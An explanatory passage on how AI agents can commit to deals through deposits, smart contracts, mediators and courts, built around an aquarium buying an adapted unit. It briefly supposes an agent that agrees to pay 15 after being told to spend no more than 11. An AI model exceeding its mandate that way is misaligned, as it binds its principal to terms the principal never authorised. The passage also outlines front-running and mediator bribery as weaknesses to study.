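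The deposit's effect depends on when the aquarium would lose it. If the aquarium lost its deposit of 12 whenever it didn't use the option, it would pay 11 even for a plain unit, and the supplier would have no reason to adapt the unit.

Renegotiation could still undo this arrangement. If the option had lapsed, both firms would gain by cancelling the deposit and trading at 1, so the escrow would have to refuse even a joint request. A program with no way to cancel could do that, but it would also block changes that both firms wanted for good reasons. The aquarium might also get around the rule by having a sister company buy the unit.

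Smart contracts have security problems of their own. Many run on blockchains, which are shared records that many computers maintain. The operator who decides the order in which messages enter the record can often read them first. If the aquarium's agent invites bids through a smart contract, this operator could see a bid of 11 and insert a bid of 10.9 from a supplier that has paid the operator. Sun and colleagues report that this kind of front-running already happens in markets for digital assets.

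A mediator may also take bribes. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, two drivers at a crossing follow random signals from a mediator. A driver's payoff averages about 4.3 if the mediator is honest, but is 7 if that driver always goes first. The driver could therefore pay the mediator up to about 2.7 each time to rig the signals, and the rigging might go unnoticed because the other driver would just seem unlucky.

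An agent could also give a smart contract false information, or flood the network so that a rival's commitment doesn't arrive. Most existing systems watch for cheating and penalise it, because making it technically impossible is harder. Penalties work badly when an agent gains more from cheating once than the penalty takes away, and Sun and colleagues cite a $20 million loss that resulted from this kind of weakness.

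Cryptography can prevent some of these attacks. If suppliers submit sealed bids and open them only after the deadline, an operator can't read them early. Sun and colleagues call for experiments on how well AI agents cooperate when their commitment devices have such weaknesses, but didn't run any.

### Going to court

Legal contracts have an advantage over most technical devices because they bind the company, which still exists after it deletes an agent or changes the agent's instructions. If an aquarium breaks a deal with a supplier, for example, the supplier can sue the aquarium whichever agent made the deal.

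The supplier first has to show that the aquarium is responsible for what its agent did. The review *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous AI agents, and that the EU's AI Act classifies systems by risk but doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent exceeds its mandate.

Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways to fill the gap. One is for a government to require every agent that makes contracts to register with a person or company that is liable for everything the agent does. This fits the aquarium deal well, but it would go beyond most existing law, which rarely holds people liable for actions they couldn't foresee or prevent.

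Suppose the aquarium told its agent to spend no more than 11, but the agent agreed to pay 15. Under ordinary rules, a principal must honour a deal if the agent had authority to make it or appeared to have it. A signed mandate with a limit of 11 could help settle whether the aquarium must pay, if the supplier had seen it. The question is harder if the aquarium had only told the agent to "get the tanks ready for spring".

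Governments could instead make agents legal persons, as they did with corporations. The supplier could then sue the agent itself. But a judgment for 11 would be worth little unless the agent owned assets that a court could seize.

Neither approach would help a court determine whether the supplier had adapted the unit properly. An expert might be able to tell, but for a deal worth $11,000, the expert and the lawyers could cost more than the sum in dispute. Courts also usually enforce new terms that both sides have accepted, so a court might hold the supplier to a price of 1 even if it agreed because it had no other buyer.

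A contract can also fail because it doesn't cover what happened. The aquarium might replace its filter collars while the supplier is adapting the unit to fit the old ones. An escrow program, following its code, might then withhold payment for good work. People who expect to keep doing business with each other often settle such cases through shared norms rather than the written terms. Hadfield and Koh ask how developers could build AI agents that do the same, but leave the question open.
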